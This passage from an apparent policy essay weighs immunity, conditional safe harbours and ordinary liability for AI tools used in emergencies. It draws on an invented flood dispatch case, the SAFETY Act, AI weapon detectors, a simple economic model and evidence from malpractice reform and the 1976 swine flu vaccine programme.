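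Weismann and Holder stress that a state's immunity law cannot override federal civil rights law. It is unclear how much this helps patients. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in federally funded health programmes, but the two federal trial courts that Weismann and Holder compare disagreed about whether patients may sue over unintentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump also told federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority. Weismann and Holder think that discrimination claims survive the PREP Act too. However, while the government can still enforce civil rights law, the Act may well block a patient's claim for compensation.

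Similar bias could be harder to find in an AI tool. Anyone could read the SOFA formula and ask why it included creatinine, but the reasons a dispatch tool ranked a call low may appear only in the developer's tests. A lawsuit can force the developer to disclose those tests, but immunity can end the lawsuit before that happens. A negligence claim is a clumsy way to deal with bias, though, because one family has to prove that the tool misjudged one call. The difficulty of finding bias is therefore a stronger argument for access to evidence than for any particular rule about fault.

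*No protocol and no liability* criticised New York's 2020 immunity for triage decisions because hospitals' guidelines might steer scarce resources away from disabled, older and minority patients. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2021.

### Consumer and civil rights groups

Consumer and civil rights groups have repeatedly opposed liability shields for AI companies since 2025, though their campaigns were about AI law in general rather than emergencies. Most of the campaigns concerned preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A coalition letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (2025) called a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws a "total immunity provision" and argued that holding companies accountable encourages people to adopt new technology by giving them a reason to trust it. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) compared the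 idea to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and warned against repeating that mistake "at a far larger scale".

In June 2026, more than 130 groups opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a preemption bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America complained in its *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* that the bill would let AI companies do whatever they want "with impunity". Disability Rights California and Equal Rights Advocates were among those that signed a letter to Senate leaders, which Check My Ads hosts.

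However, preemption is different from immunity, and blocking state AI statutes might still allow ordinary negligence suits, depending on the wording. "Total immunity" therefore probably overstates the effect. The groups' position on emergency immunity is inferred from their general view that people harmed by AI should be able to hold its makers accountable.

Some of these groups want developers to face more than ordinary liability. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote a model bill that treats chatbots as products. A New Jersey bill based on it would make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill might not help the flood family, because the call-taker was the one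 using the ranking tool. It might help someone who spoke directly to an AI call-taker.

### The cost of proving that you were careful

Even a defendant who did nothing wrong may have to spend years proving it. *When the Wrong People are Immune* (2020) makes this argument about doctors who ration care in good faith under documented guidelines, citing jurors' hindsight and the psychological stress of possible liability. In a survey of 282 physicians who had recently faced claims, cited in *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, 56.4% reported significant psychological reactions. Among 7,164 American surgeons, those involved in a malpractice suit in the previous two years reported more burnout, depression and suicidal thoughts. These figures don't show whether the lawsuits or the distress came first, since an exhausted surgeon may also make more mistakes.

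Defenders of ordinary liability can reply that immunity does not keep people out of court. *Health Law* (2010) warns volunteer doctors that state immunity laws do not guarantee they won't be sued. In the Wehner family's case, Michigan law protected the ambulance crews, but the parties were still arguing over gross negligence in an appeals court more than three years after the death. This reply is only partly persuasive, because immunity can end many weaker cases earlier and discourage families from bringing them.

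A better reply is that the law can spare the employee without taking away the family's claim. Since 1988, when someone sues over a federal employee's negligence at work, the United States has generally replaced the employee as the defendant. A state could do the same for call-takers and their employers. That would answer most of the objection for responders, although a call-taker might still have to testify. It would not help a small developer, which could spend more on defending one suit than it earned from the county. But most companies face that risk and insure against it, and it is hard to see why companies that sell emergency software should be an exception.

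### What the flood family could still claim

The call-taker would probably win under ordinary negligence law. The county could probably defend switching the tool on that night, but its failure to test the tool beforehand would be much harder to defend. The family would still have to overcome the legal protections many public bodies already have, and keeping ordinary liability would not by itself repeal a statute like North Carolina's.

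The developer would be the most exposed to liability. The family could sue it for negligent testing and, if a court accepted that software is a product, for a defective tool. If the developer had told the county plainly about the gap in its testing, a claim for failure to warn would fail and more of the blame would shift to the county.

Even with no immunity at all, the family would probably recover nothing from anyone if every boat was already out.

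## The case for protection with conditions

Full immunity would let the flood tool's developer skip its tests without risking liability, while ordinary law may not hold the company liable often enough to make testing worthwhile. A legislature could instead protect only those who did the safety work before the disaster, and withdraw the protection from anyone who hides errors, uses the tool outside its tested range or acts with gross negligence. No legislature appears to have created such a safe harbour for emergency AI. Legislators would have to borrow its parts, mainly from a 2002 American statute on anti-terrorism technology and from ethicists who wrote about AI during the COVID-19 pandemic.

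Making protection conditional on a safety test can lead a company to run a test it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, a yearly test on disaster calls cost the developer $100,000 and saved it $50,000 a year in damages if one family in ten won. Suppose the company also spends $80,000 a year defending and settling claims over errors that the test would not have caught. Under ordinary liability, it pays $130,000 without the test and $180,000 with it. If passing the test also freed it from every claim, it would pay $100,000 with the test and still $130,000 without, so it would run the test. But families with claims over the errors the test misses would lose settlements they would otherwise have received.

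### Safety work before the crisis

In June 2020 four Cambridge researchers, Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* calling for "ethics with urgency". They argued that a crisis does not excuse neglecting oversight and risk assessment, so people have to learn to do both as fast as they deploy the technology. CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), a summary from one of their research centres, gives three minimum requirements: quick exercises to anticipate risks, checks that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight. Much of this work can happen in advance. Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, reports that Whittlestone wanted developers to anticipate problems and build in safety and reliability. *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events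 on Social Media* (2022) describes the same proposal as "ethics by design", which means considering ethical risks throughout development.

The four researchers suggested that this would speed up deployment because people would trust the technology more. That seems plausible for an app that people choose to install, but 911 callers don't choose the software that ranks them. A dispatch center would instead save time because its director could switch on a tested tool without stopping to wonder whether it works.

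The proposal offers a reasonable account of what a developer or county should have to do to earn protection from liability, although it was not written about lawsuits.

### How the SAFETY Act works

Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act, in 2002 so that the threat of lawsuits would not keep useful anti-terrorism products off the market. It covers equipment, services and software, including products that limit harm after an attack.

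A seller starts by applying to the US Department of Homeland Security with evidence that its product works. The criteria in the U.S. Code include earlier government use or proven effectiveness, the size of the potential liability, and whether the product would probably stay off the market without protection. The department can approve a product that fails some of them. Its *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) give officials 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to approve it, refuse it or ask for more information. They can add another 45 days, and a seller has no right of appeal. This process is too slow for any company to complete during a flood.

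The department then decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The U.S. Code's *Risk management* section bars it from requiring more than the seller can reasonably buy at a price that leaves the product affordable. The seller can owe no more than the required amount for all claims from one attack. Suppose the department requires $10 million of cover, and an attack kills 50 people whose families could each prove a loss of $1 million. The families would share $10 million, or $200,000 each. They could not win punitive damages, and any insurance or government benefits they received for the attack would reduce their award. On the department's reading of the Act, they could sue only the seller, and only in federal court, so the agency that bought the product would owe them nothing.

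This level of protection is called Designation. A higher level, Certification, requires the department to review the design and conclude that the product is safe and will perform as intended. The seller is then presumed to have the "government contractor defence", which bars claims that the design was defective or that the seller failed to warn of a danger. A family can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller, in its application, deliberately deceived the department, so Certification comes close to full immunity.

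The department can also grant a temporary designation, including for emergency use, to promising products that still need field trials. The designation normally lasts no more than 36 months. The department can restrict where and how the seller uses the product, and can end the protection at any time.

The protection applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an event was an act of terrorism. In the invented case, the developer of a designated dispatch tool could have claimed the cap if somebody had flooded the county by blowing up a dam, but not when rain caused the flood.

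The best-known attempt to use the Act in court did not involve AI. In October 2017 a gunman killed dozens of people at a concert on MGM Resorts' land in Las Vegas. Less than six months earlier, Claims Journal (2018) reports, the department had certified services of the concert's security company, CSC, including crowd management. In 2018 MGM sued hundreds of victims, seeking no money, only a ruling that the Act freed it from liability. According to The Columbian, nobody had tested the law in court before. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) explains MGM's argument that the Act was broad enough to cover a mass shooting whose motive was unknown. The department replied that its secretary had not determined that the Act covered the shooting. In 2019 MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million to settle the victims' claims, apparently before any court had ruled on its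 argument.

### AI products under the Act

The AI products best known for holding this protection are weapon detectors, which schools, stadiums and workplaces buy for security rather than disaster response. The approved products closest to a dispatch tool are two software platforms, 911inform, which locates emergency calls and displays events on a dashboard, and Titan HST, which lets organisations send safety messages. The Department of Homeland Security approved 911inform in August 2024 and Titan HST in July 2026, according to its *Designations* list. Neither description mentions ranking callers.

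ZeroEyes, whose software looks for guns in camera footage, went through the scheme in stages. In May 2022 it announced a test-stage designation, the first designation of any kind for video analytics (ZeroEyes, 2022). According to Security Informed, it earned the full designation in 2024 after showing a history of successful deployment and thorough testing. *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*, published by Urgent Communications, describes the protection as also removing customers' liability for claims from acts of terrorism.

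Omnilert sells a similar product. On 22 January 2025 a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding others. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) reports that Omnilert's software, connected to the school's cameras, did not detect the gun. Omnilert said the gunman was too far from the cameras. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* list shows that the department designated the product two months later, on 21 March. That October the software flagged a pupil's crisp packet as a possible gun at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, and police officers handcuffed him, although the school district's security staff had already cancelled the alert.

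Antonyous Henin, a survivor of the Antioch shooting whose arm was grazed by a bullet (Landymore, *Under the Radar*), filed suit in a Tennessee state court in May 2026 against Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he claims that the design was defective, that Omnilert misled buyers, and that it failed to warn them how much the software depended on lighting, camera placement and distance from the weapon.

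The SAFETY Act seems to have played no part in the case so far. It covers only attacks on or after the date a designation takes effect, so the March approval came too late to cover the shooting, unless Omnilert already held a test-stage designation. There is also no sign that the secretary has called the shooting an act of terrorism, and unless that happens, Henin can sue in state court as if the approval did not exist.

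Evolv makes walk-through and bag scanners. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of exaggerating what its AI could do, citing, among other things, a scanner's failure to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. The Department of Homeland Security nevertheless approved its bag scanner in May 2026. A month later, Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026) announced that both of the company's core products now held SAFETY Act designation. In September the department again approved the walk-through scanner, which it describes simply as a metal detector. That description suggests the approval may rest on how well the scanner finds metal, regardless of what the company has said about its AI.

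We can learn little from these products about how courts would treat protected AI, because no court is known to have decided a case based on the protection. But a disaster version would take effect often if it depended on emergency declarations, because governors issue them for floods and wildfires every year.

### Seven conditions, applied to the flood

The statutes and the ethicists' proposals together supply seven conditions. Each is meant to stop a particular failure.

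| Condition | What it prevents | A similar existing or proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | The disaster is the tool's first real test | SAFETY Act designation |
| Stated range of use | A buyer uses the tool on cases unlike those in its tests | The RISE Act's duty to disclose known limits |
| Logging | Nobody can find out why the tool erred | The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs |
| Error reporting | A fault that one county has discovered kills someone in the next | The RISE Act's 30-day deadline for updating documents |
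| Human fallback | The tool's mistake becomes the final decision | The EU AI Act's human oversight |
| End date | Protection outlasts the evidence or the emergency | The 36-month limit on test-stage designations |
| Gross negligence floor | Good paperwork shields reckless conduct | North Carolina's rule for 911 centres and their vendors |

The flood tool fails the first condition because no public body had examined it. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, a review, goes further than refusing protection to immature technology and recommends holding it back altogether. A state emergency office that reviewed the tool would presumably have asked for its sensitivity on disaster calls, meaning the share of people in real danger whom it ranks as urgent. Suppose the tool had caught 180 of 200 such callers in old recordings, and tired staff with a long queue had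 caught 160. Approving the tool would then be sensible, but the office would be accepting in advance that the tool will miss about one in ten callers in real danger, and the woman in the flood could have been one of them.

If the developer had stated that the tool suited only ordinary days, the county would have lost its protection by switching the tool on that night. The developer would have kept its protection unless its sales staff had advertised the tool for floods. But every disaster is partly outside the range of past tests, so a strict rule would remove protection just when an agency needs the tool. The range should therefore be defined by things staff can check at the time, such as the number of calls an hour, the languages the tool handles and the quality of the phone line. Henin's complaint about undisclosed limits suggests that buyers often don't get this information.

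A log would contain the recording of the woman's call, the transcript, the ranking, the model version and what the call-taker did. Her family could use it to learn what plaintiffs in earlier software cases often couldn't, such as whether the software misheard her over the noise of the water or understood her and still ranked her low. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* calls for something similar in the COVID-19 app it proposes, a transparent and auditable algorithm with built-in evaluation. If the county or the developer failed to keep the log, whichever was responsible should lose its protection.

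Error reporting would matter in the flood case only if there had been earlier errors. If another county had told the developer that the tool ranked shouting callers too low, and the developer had not reported it, the developer would lose its protection. If the woman's death was the first sign of the fault, reporting it would help only later callers. The SAFETY Act is weak on this point because the seller obligations listed in the department's rules concern insurance, not failures in use.

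The county did have a person in the loop, but that person was badly rushed. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* warns against presenting early, experimental AI as an immediate replacement for human expertise, and a call-taker with no time to disagree with a ranking adds little expertise. It also matters which outputs people check. At Omnilert, trained staff verify each alert, so they can catch a false alarm but not a gun the software missed, because they receive no alert to check. Dispatch staff who check only the calls ranked urgent would likewise miss emergencies that were ranked too low. A better rule would have someone call back every low-ranked caller within, say, 20 minutes. That might have saved the woman, depending on how fast the water rose.

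The end date would probably not have affected that night, unless the county had left its licence unused until the approval expired. It would matter more afterwards, if the county kept using the tool on ordinary calls and expected the same protection.

Even if the county and the developer had met every other condition, the gross negligence floor would still let the family sue over a warning the director ignored or test results the developer concealed. The SAFETY Act has no such floor for certified products, because its contractor defence depends on whether the seller was honest with the department.

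In the flood case, the developer and the county would both face ordinary negligence claims, much as they would with no special protection. The call-taker can't apply for approval or keep the logs, so she should not lose protection when those conditions aren't met. It would be fairer to protect her unless she was grossly negligent herself.

The result changes if the developer had tested the tool on disaster calls and the county had run a trial, but the tool still misranked the woman. The family would then recover nothing from the developer or the county unless the state offered an indemnity or a compensation fund. A liability cap like the SAFETY Act's would be better for the family than immunity, because one family's claim would probably fit within the insurance.

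### Small agencies

A rural emergency centre with two dispatchers can't run a study of an AI tool. Pouresmaeil and colleagues note that building ethics into disaster AI may take specialised expertise in both AI and ethics, which few such centres have. In the early years of the SAFETY Act, six commenters told the Department of Homeland Security that its application form was extremely burdensome and that only large companies had the resources to complete it. The department accepted that the burden was significant and promised a simpler form. It approved only six products in the scheme's first 16 months, though the pace then rose sharply. A 2008 article published by the Federal Bar Association described the Act as still "massively underused", with about 150 approvals. A disaster scheme with similar paperwork could end up protecting mostly large vendors and big cities.

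Counties could share the testing, though, and a state could approve a tool once for all of them. The SAFETY Act does something similar with block designations. The department approves a type of product, and later sellers fill in only part of the form, without proving its technical merits again. Each county would then have duties like those in the defibrillator statutes, such as maintaining the tool and training its staff, and would also have to stay within the approved range.

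An agency that still couldn't comply could use the tool under ordinary liability. The department made the same point about sellers, who are free to do business without its approval. This is a fair answer, but it's awkward that the family of someone who died in a small county could sue for ordinary negligence, while a family in the city next door could not do so for the same mistake with the same tool.

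### Approvals that outlive their evidence

Sellers treat a designation as proof of quality. Omnilert (2025) announced its own by writing that recognition is "only given to effective anti-terrorism products and services". The department may have been right to approve the product, since one missed gun far from a camera is weak evidence of how it performs overall. But outsiders can't judge whether it was, because the department treats everything in an application as confidential, even the fact that a company applied. Its public lists describe each product but give no accuracy figures.

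AI makes the problem worse because the product keeps changing. The department's description of Omnilert's product includes "model and software updates", so the designation seems to extend to models that did not exist when officials reviewed it. An earlier version of the rules would have ended protection automatically if a seller made a significant change without approval. Sellers objected that a family's lawyers could later portray almost any change as significant, and the American Bar Association's public contract lawyers argued that protection should end only for products deployed after the department gives notice. The department largely gave way, and protection now never ends automatically or retroactively. If officials do not respond within 60 days to a seller's notice of a change, the change counts as approved. That may be acceptable for a vehicle barrier, but it is much harder to defend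 for a model that its developer retrains every few months.

Protection can also outlast its end date. A full designation lasts five to eight years, but any unit the seller deploys in that time stays protected for as long as it is in use. The U.S. Senate's *Extending Anti-Terrorism Protections Act of 2025* (2025), which has not left committee, would let the department extend protection while a renewal is pending. According to BillTrack50, the seller would have to file a complete application at least 165 days before its protection expired.

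A disaster statute could avoid much of this by approving a particular version of a model, publishing its test results, and requiring a new test after each major update. The sellers' complaint still has some force, because if a family could argue in every case that the approval had lapsed, a careful developer might spend years in the kind of litigation that protection is supposed to prevent. As a compromise, the approving body could decide when an approval ends and announce the date publicly. Courts could remove protection retroactively only if a developer or an agency had concealed errors. Under this rule, the county's director could have checked before the flood whether her version of the tool was still approved.

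## Whether fear of lawsuits keeps useful tools out of emergencies

Supporters of immunity predict that without it companies won't sell emergency tools and agencies won't use them. If they are right, some people will die under ordinary liability whom the tools could have saved. Otherwise, immunity mostly removes a reason to test the tools. The case for a safe harbour depends on the same prediction.

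### A small model of the developer's choice

Suppose a tool works with probability p. When it works it gives the public a benefit b, and when it fails it does harm h. The developer collects a share s of the benefit through its price and pays a share L of the harm through lawsuits. If it cares only about money, it supplies the tool when

s·p·b > L·(1 − p)·h

The public is better off with the tool whenever p·b > (1 − p)·h, which is the same test without s and L.

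Let b = 1, h = 3 and s = 0.2, so one failure does as much harm as three successes do good, and the developer earns a fifth of the good the tool does. A tool that works 90% of the time then gives the public a net benefit of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 per use. A tool that works half the time does the public a net harm of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 per use. The table gives the developer's gain or loss from each.

| Share of harm the developer pays (L) | Tool that works 90% of the time | Tool that works 50% of the time |
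|---|---|---|
| 1 (full liability) | 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, stays out | 0.10 − 1.50 = −1.40, stays out |
| 0.2 | 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, sells | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, stays out |
| 0 (immunity) | 0.18, sells | 0.10, sells |

The fully liable developer keeps a good tool off the market because it pays for every failure but earns only a fifth of the value of each success. The immune developer sells a harmful one because any income is profit. At L = 0.2 the developer gets both decisions right, because when L equals s it pays for the same share of the harm as it earns of the benefit, so it profits only if the tool does the public more good than harm. Lawmakers wouldn't need to set L at exactly 0.2. With these figures, any L between about 0.07 and 0.6 keeps the good tool on the market and the harmful one off it.

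Under American negligence law, L is well below 1, because few injured people sue and those who do must prove fault. In the earlier testing example, one family in four or one in ten won. If we use those rates for L, a developer at L = 0.25 sells any tool that works more than about 79% of the time, close to the 75% at which a tool starts to do more good than harm. At L = 0.1, it sells any tool that works more than 60% of the time, including some that do more harm than good.

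That result depends heavily on s, which gives the supporters their best argument. In the invented flood, a $50,000 licence saved ten people. If a jury would value each life at $1 million, the developer earned at most 0.5% of the value of the lives saved. With s = 0.005, even a developer at L = 0.1 would stay out unless its tool worked more than 98% of the time. A legislature could lower L, but the county could also raise s by paying more for the tool.

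The model treats p as fixed, but a developer can raise p by testing, and immunity weakens its reason to do so. The model also leaves out reputation, which works like extra liability because a vendor whose tool fails publicly in one county may lose business in others. It leaves out insurance, which turns an unpredictable loss into a premium if somebody will sell the policy, and contracts, which let a county take over some of the vendor's risk without a new statute. Finally, it leaves out the cost of fighting baseless suits. A company that pays for harm its product didn't cause can face an L above 1, and fear of such payments stopped a national vaccination programme in 1976.

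### What doctors and managers did when the law protected them

Emergency doctors have reason to worry about lawsuits. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* cites a survey in which 8.7% of emergency doctors had faced a claim in the previous year, and an estimate that over 75% will be named in a suit during their careers. Many people think this fear leads doctors to order scans and admit patients mainly to protect themselves.

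Legal changes in three states provide something close to a test. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, changed the standard for emergency care from ordinary to gross negligence, which is roughly the protection that supporters want for the call-taker. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared how practice changed in each state after its reform with the change in neighbouring states over the same years, to avoid mistaking a national trend for an effect of the law. It used a random 5% sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, from 1997 to 2011. The sample included almost 4 million emergency visits, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

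They looked at three outcomes in each state: CT and MRI scans, hospital admissions and charges per visit. They found no reduction in eight of the nine comparisons. In the other, charges per visit in Georgia fell by 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 6.2%). They concluded that physicians seem "less motivated by legal risk than they believe themselves to be", in passages reproduced in PNHP's *Will malpractice reform prevent "defensive medicine"?*.

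Weak reforms don't explain this result. *The net effects of medical malpractice tort reform on health insurance losses* cites evidence that malpractice claims in Texas fell by 60% and the payout per claim by 30%, although Texas capped some damages at the same time, so the new standard can't account for the whole drop.

The study is weaker evidence on whether doctors would adopt a new tool. Ordering a scan is an established habit that takes the doctor little effort and reassures the patient. A doctor could keep ordering scans after the law changed and still refuse to rely on a ranking from an unfamiliar tool for fear of what a jury might think.

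Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber later found a somewhat larger effect in the US military health system, where active-duty personnel treated in military hospitals could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* reports that removing the possibility of a lawsuit lowered inpatient spending by 5%. That is still modest for a complete bar on lawsuits.

During the pandemic, most states shielded nursing homes from COVID-19 lawsuits, and the homes' response should worry supporters of immunity for deployers. A study published in June 2026 followed 13,205 homes from January 2018 to March 2023 and compared staffing changes after each state's law with changes in states that passed none. According to CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity*, protected homes cut staff hours by about 2.5% relative to the others, or nearly eight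 hours a day in an average home. The cuts fell mainly on nursing assistants, who provide most of the direct care. Hours for registered nurses, who often do administrative work, stayed the same.

The researchers suggest that managers who were less exposed to lawsuits had less reason to search for expensive staff during a shortage. UCLA Health's *Nursing home staffing declined in states that protected facilities from COVID-19 malpractice* notes that the study did not measure whether residents came to harm. Hard-hit states may also have differed in ways that the comparison missed. Still, the study concerns an emergency, and the people who responded to the legal protection were managers deciding how much to spend on safety. The county director deciding whether to pay for a trial of the flood tool is in the same position, unlike the emergency doctors in Texas.

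Liability protection might also work by attracting people to a field instead of changing how they practise, which is closer to the supporters' claim about vendors. *Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians* found more doctors relative to the population after the state's 2003 law than before it. The surgeons who wrote it had seen their own insurance premiums drop by 55%, and a before-and-after comparison in one growing state can't rule out other causes. The law professor David Hyman and three colleagues later studied the same reform and found no measurable improvement in the supply of doctors.

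### Whether Good Samaritan laws produce more rescuers

Good Samaritan statutes also assume that fear of lawsuits keeps people from helping. California passed the first in 1959, after a story spread that several doctors had ignored a woman injured on a ski slope. Commentators who searched the law reports found no earlier case in which a court had held a doctor liable for free emergency care. But doctors may fear being sued as much as they fear losing in court.

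Waisman (2013), in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, found only two surveys of whether Good Samaritan statutes worked. In 1963, when about two-thirds of states had such a law, the American Medical Association asked doctors whether fear of a claim made them unwilling to treat a stranger outside their office or hospital. The share who said yes was 50.0% in states with a statute and 50.5% in states without one. The second survey reportedly found that the share of doctors in one state who would stop at an accident was 50% before the law passed and 49% afterwards. Waisman gives this survey little weight because its source is unclear.

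In the 1963 survey, doctors were least afraid of lawsuits, at 45.4%, in states where nobody had yet introduced an immunity bill, and most afraid, at 52.5%, where legislators had rejected one. Waisman suggests that debating immunity may spread the fear it is meant to calm. Alternatively, doctors may push for bills where they are already anxious. If Waisman is right, a public campaign for AI immunity could make a cautious director more reluctant to use a tool, at least until the bill passes.

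People may also not know that the law protects them. StatPearls describes a study in which many trainee doctors were reluctant to help outside work because they feared liability. After learning about Good Samaritan laws, most said that knowing earlier would have made them more likely to help. People don't always do what they say they would on a questionnaire, but the finding suggests that an agency could ease much of its staff's fear by explaining existing law.

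The actual legal risk to rescuers looks small. Researchers searched 30 years of American verdicts, settlements and appeals for suits over giving or failing to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They found 167 that alleged negligence, fewer than six a year nationwide, according to the American Heart Association's *Worried about legal risk of doing CPR?* (2019). Many disputes never appear in these records, so the true number is higher.

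Most people who meet an emergency seem to need no legal encouragement to help. Hyman spent more than four years collecting news reports of bystanders who failed to help and records from organisations that give awards for rescue. The University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* reports that he found about 1.7 documented failures to rescue a year, compared with 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety and 1,003 in which they did not, or roughly 740 rescues for every failure. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else.

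The ratio probably makes bystanders look better than they are, because nobody gets an award for walking past and most such cases never reach a newspaper. Hyman also wasn't testing immunity. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* he presents the project as a check on the assumption, common among people who want a legal duty to rescue, that bystanders often do nothing. His findings carry over to the flood only for the people responding to it. A call-taker with a drowning woman on the line has a strong impulse to use whatever might help her, while a software company choosing its markets has no comparable impulse.

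Waisman argues that if the statutes don't lead more people to attempt rescues, the remaining reason for them is fairness. He thinks fairness justifies protecting only lay rescuers whose ordinary carelessness leaves the victim no worse off. The flood tool would fail that test if it moved the woman behind callers who would otherwise have come after her.

### The vaccine that nobody would insure

The strongest example of liability stopping an emergency product is the American swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population. Four companies were to make 200 million doses. *Liability*, a chapter in Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's 1978 study of the programme, explains the problem that followed.

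The companies were already nervous about lawsuits after a federal appeals court, two years earlier, upheld a $200,000 award against the manufacturer Wyeth for a baby who caught polio after receiving its vaccine, because the family had not been adequately warned. In April 1976 one insurer told Merck that covering the swine flu vaccine was not feasible "at virtually any price". In May another maker, Merrell, refused to continue unless the government promised to cover its legal costs, except where it had been negligent. On 25 June the insurance industry told officials that it would not cover any manufacturer and that existing policies would end within days. The companies declined to carry the risk themselves, even temporarily. They kept making vaccine but left it in bulk, and by late July 100 million doses were in vats.

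Health officials had not expected this. Some had long doubted the industry's warnings, because companies had been leaving the vaccine business for years for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Officials also thought the main problem was awards to people the vaccine had injured. The insurers worried more about people who would fall ill by coincidence after being vaccinated. If 200 million people had an injection at the president's urging, there would be a great many such cases, and the insurers would have to investigate the claims and defend the lawsuits even if they won every one. They had no past figures to base a price on.

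Members of Congress suspected the insurers of exploiting the crisis and pressed them to make an offer. According to *Legislation*, the next chapter, American insurers agreed to cover the first layer of losses at a high price, but nobody would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, and by the end of July the insurers had withdrawn the offer. Then people who had attended a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania began dying of an unknown respiratory disease. Swine flu was suspected for a few days, until laboratories ruled it out on 5 August. By then the bill had momentum, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

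Under the law, people who said the vaccine had injured them could still file claims, but only against the federal government, which could in turn sue a manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The companies and their insurers no longer had to pay to fight baseless suits. The insurers then sold the manufacturers negligence cover for $8.5 million in premiums.

So fear of lawsuits can stall an emergency product even when the government has promised to buy it. The episode is weaker evidence that the delay did any harm, because the pandemic never arrived. More than 40 million people had the vaccine, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the body attacks its own nerves, with 25 reported deaths, according to Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*.

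A dispatch vendor's insurer, like the vaccine makers' insurers, has almost no claims history to use in setting a price. The scale is much smaller, since a county buys software for a few hundred thousand people and no president urges them to use it. But if dozens of counties run the same model, one bad update could misrank callers in all of them on the same night, and insurers are wary of losses that happen together.

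### What holds back AI in emergency work

Hospitals seem to be deterred more by doubts about AI tools themselves than by lawsuits. In late 2024, Eric Poon and colleagues surveyed 43 American health systems about obstacles to adopting AI. The most common answer was that the tools were immature (77%), followed by financial concerns (47%) and regulatory uncertainty (40%). Regulatory uncertainty may include some fear of lawsuits, but in this survey liability ranked below trust in the product and probably below cost. The survey covered hospital work in general, and a hospital overflowing with patients might answer differently.

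Evidence from emergency services is more anecdotal. The paper on rescue robots mentioned earlier blames fear of lawsuits for their low use. City officials have raised the same worry about sending unarmed teams instead of police to low-risk 911 calls. Irwin (2024), in *Community Responder Liability*, reviewed statutes and cases from all 50 states and found no lawsuit over harm caused by such a team. His organisation campaigns for these programmes, but his method is sound and applies equally to AI. He compares the legal risk of the new arrangement with the risk a city already runs, rather than with no risk.

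Irwin also found that most states fully protect a city's policy decisions, including which responders to send to which kinds of call, and that most other harm by first responders leads to liability only if it involves gross negligence. Car accidents are the main exception. If adopting a dispatch tool counts as a policy decision, many counties already have most of the protection a new immunity would give them, and a director there who still holds back has either misunderstood the law or is reacting to something else.

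Montana's legislators had a similar worry in 2025, after ambulance services described staff shortages that delayed care. McKay (2025), in *Emergency Medical Services Liability & Staffing Shortages*, advised them that a provider was unlikely to be liable for a delay caused only by short staffing or by putting other patients first. She cites a case from Great Falls in which a dispatcher first sent the ambulance to the wrong address and a man died of an asthma attack. The city admitted negligence, but the jury did not find that the delay caused his death.

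McKay's memo does identify one way the law could discourage a careful director from using the tool. In Montana, a public ambulance service generally owes a particular patient a duty only after it has done something specific for that person, such as accepting a dispatch. An unanswered call creates no such duty, but a call answered by software that promises help is coming may well create one. On the night of the flood, leaving people on hold could therefore have been legally safer for the county than answering more of them imperfectly. A legislature could remove that difference without excusing the failure to test the tool in the months when nobody did so.

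A duty of ordinary care did not keep AI out of Seattle's emergency response. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), as Irwin summarises it, Washington's highest court held that the city owed ordinary care once it had taken a 911 call and agreed to send medical help. The city's fire department began using AI on live medical calls that same year. Seattle is only one city, and others might act differently.

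Changes in insurance could affect this sooner than court rulings. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove injuries arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The exclusion would probably apply to software that talks to callers, but might not apply to a program that only ranks their calls. The clauses alone don't show that any emergency vendor has lost its cover, since insurers may not use them and specialist policies may fill the gap. If vendors did lose cover, a disaster version of the SAFETY Act would also run into trouble, because that Act's liability cap depends on sellers being able to buy insurance.

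## What shortened testing cost during COVID-19

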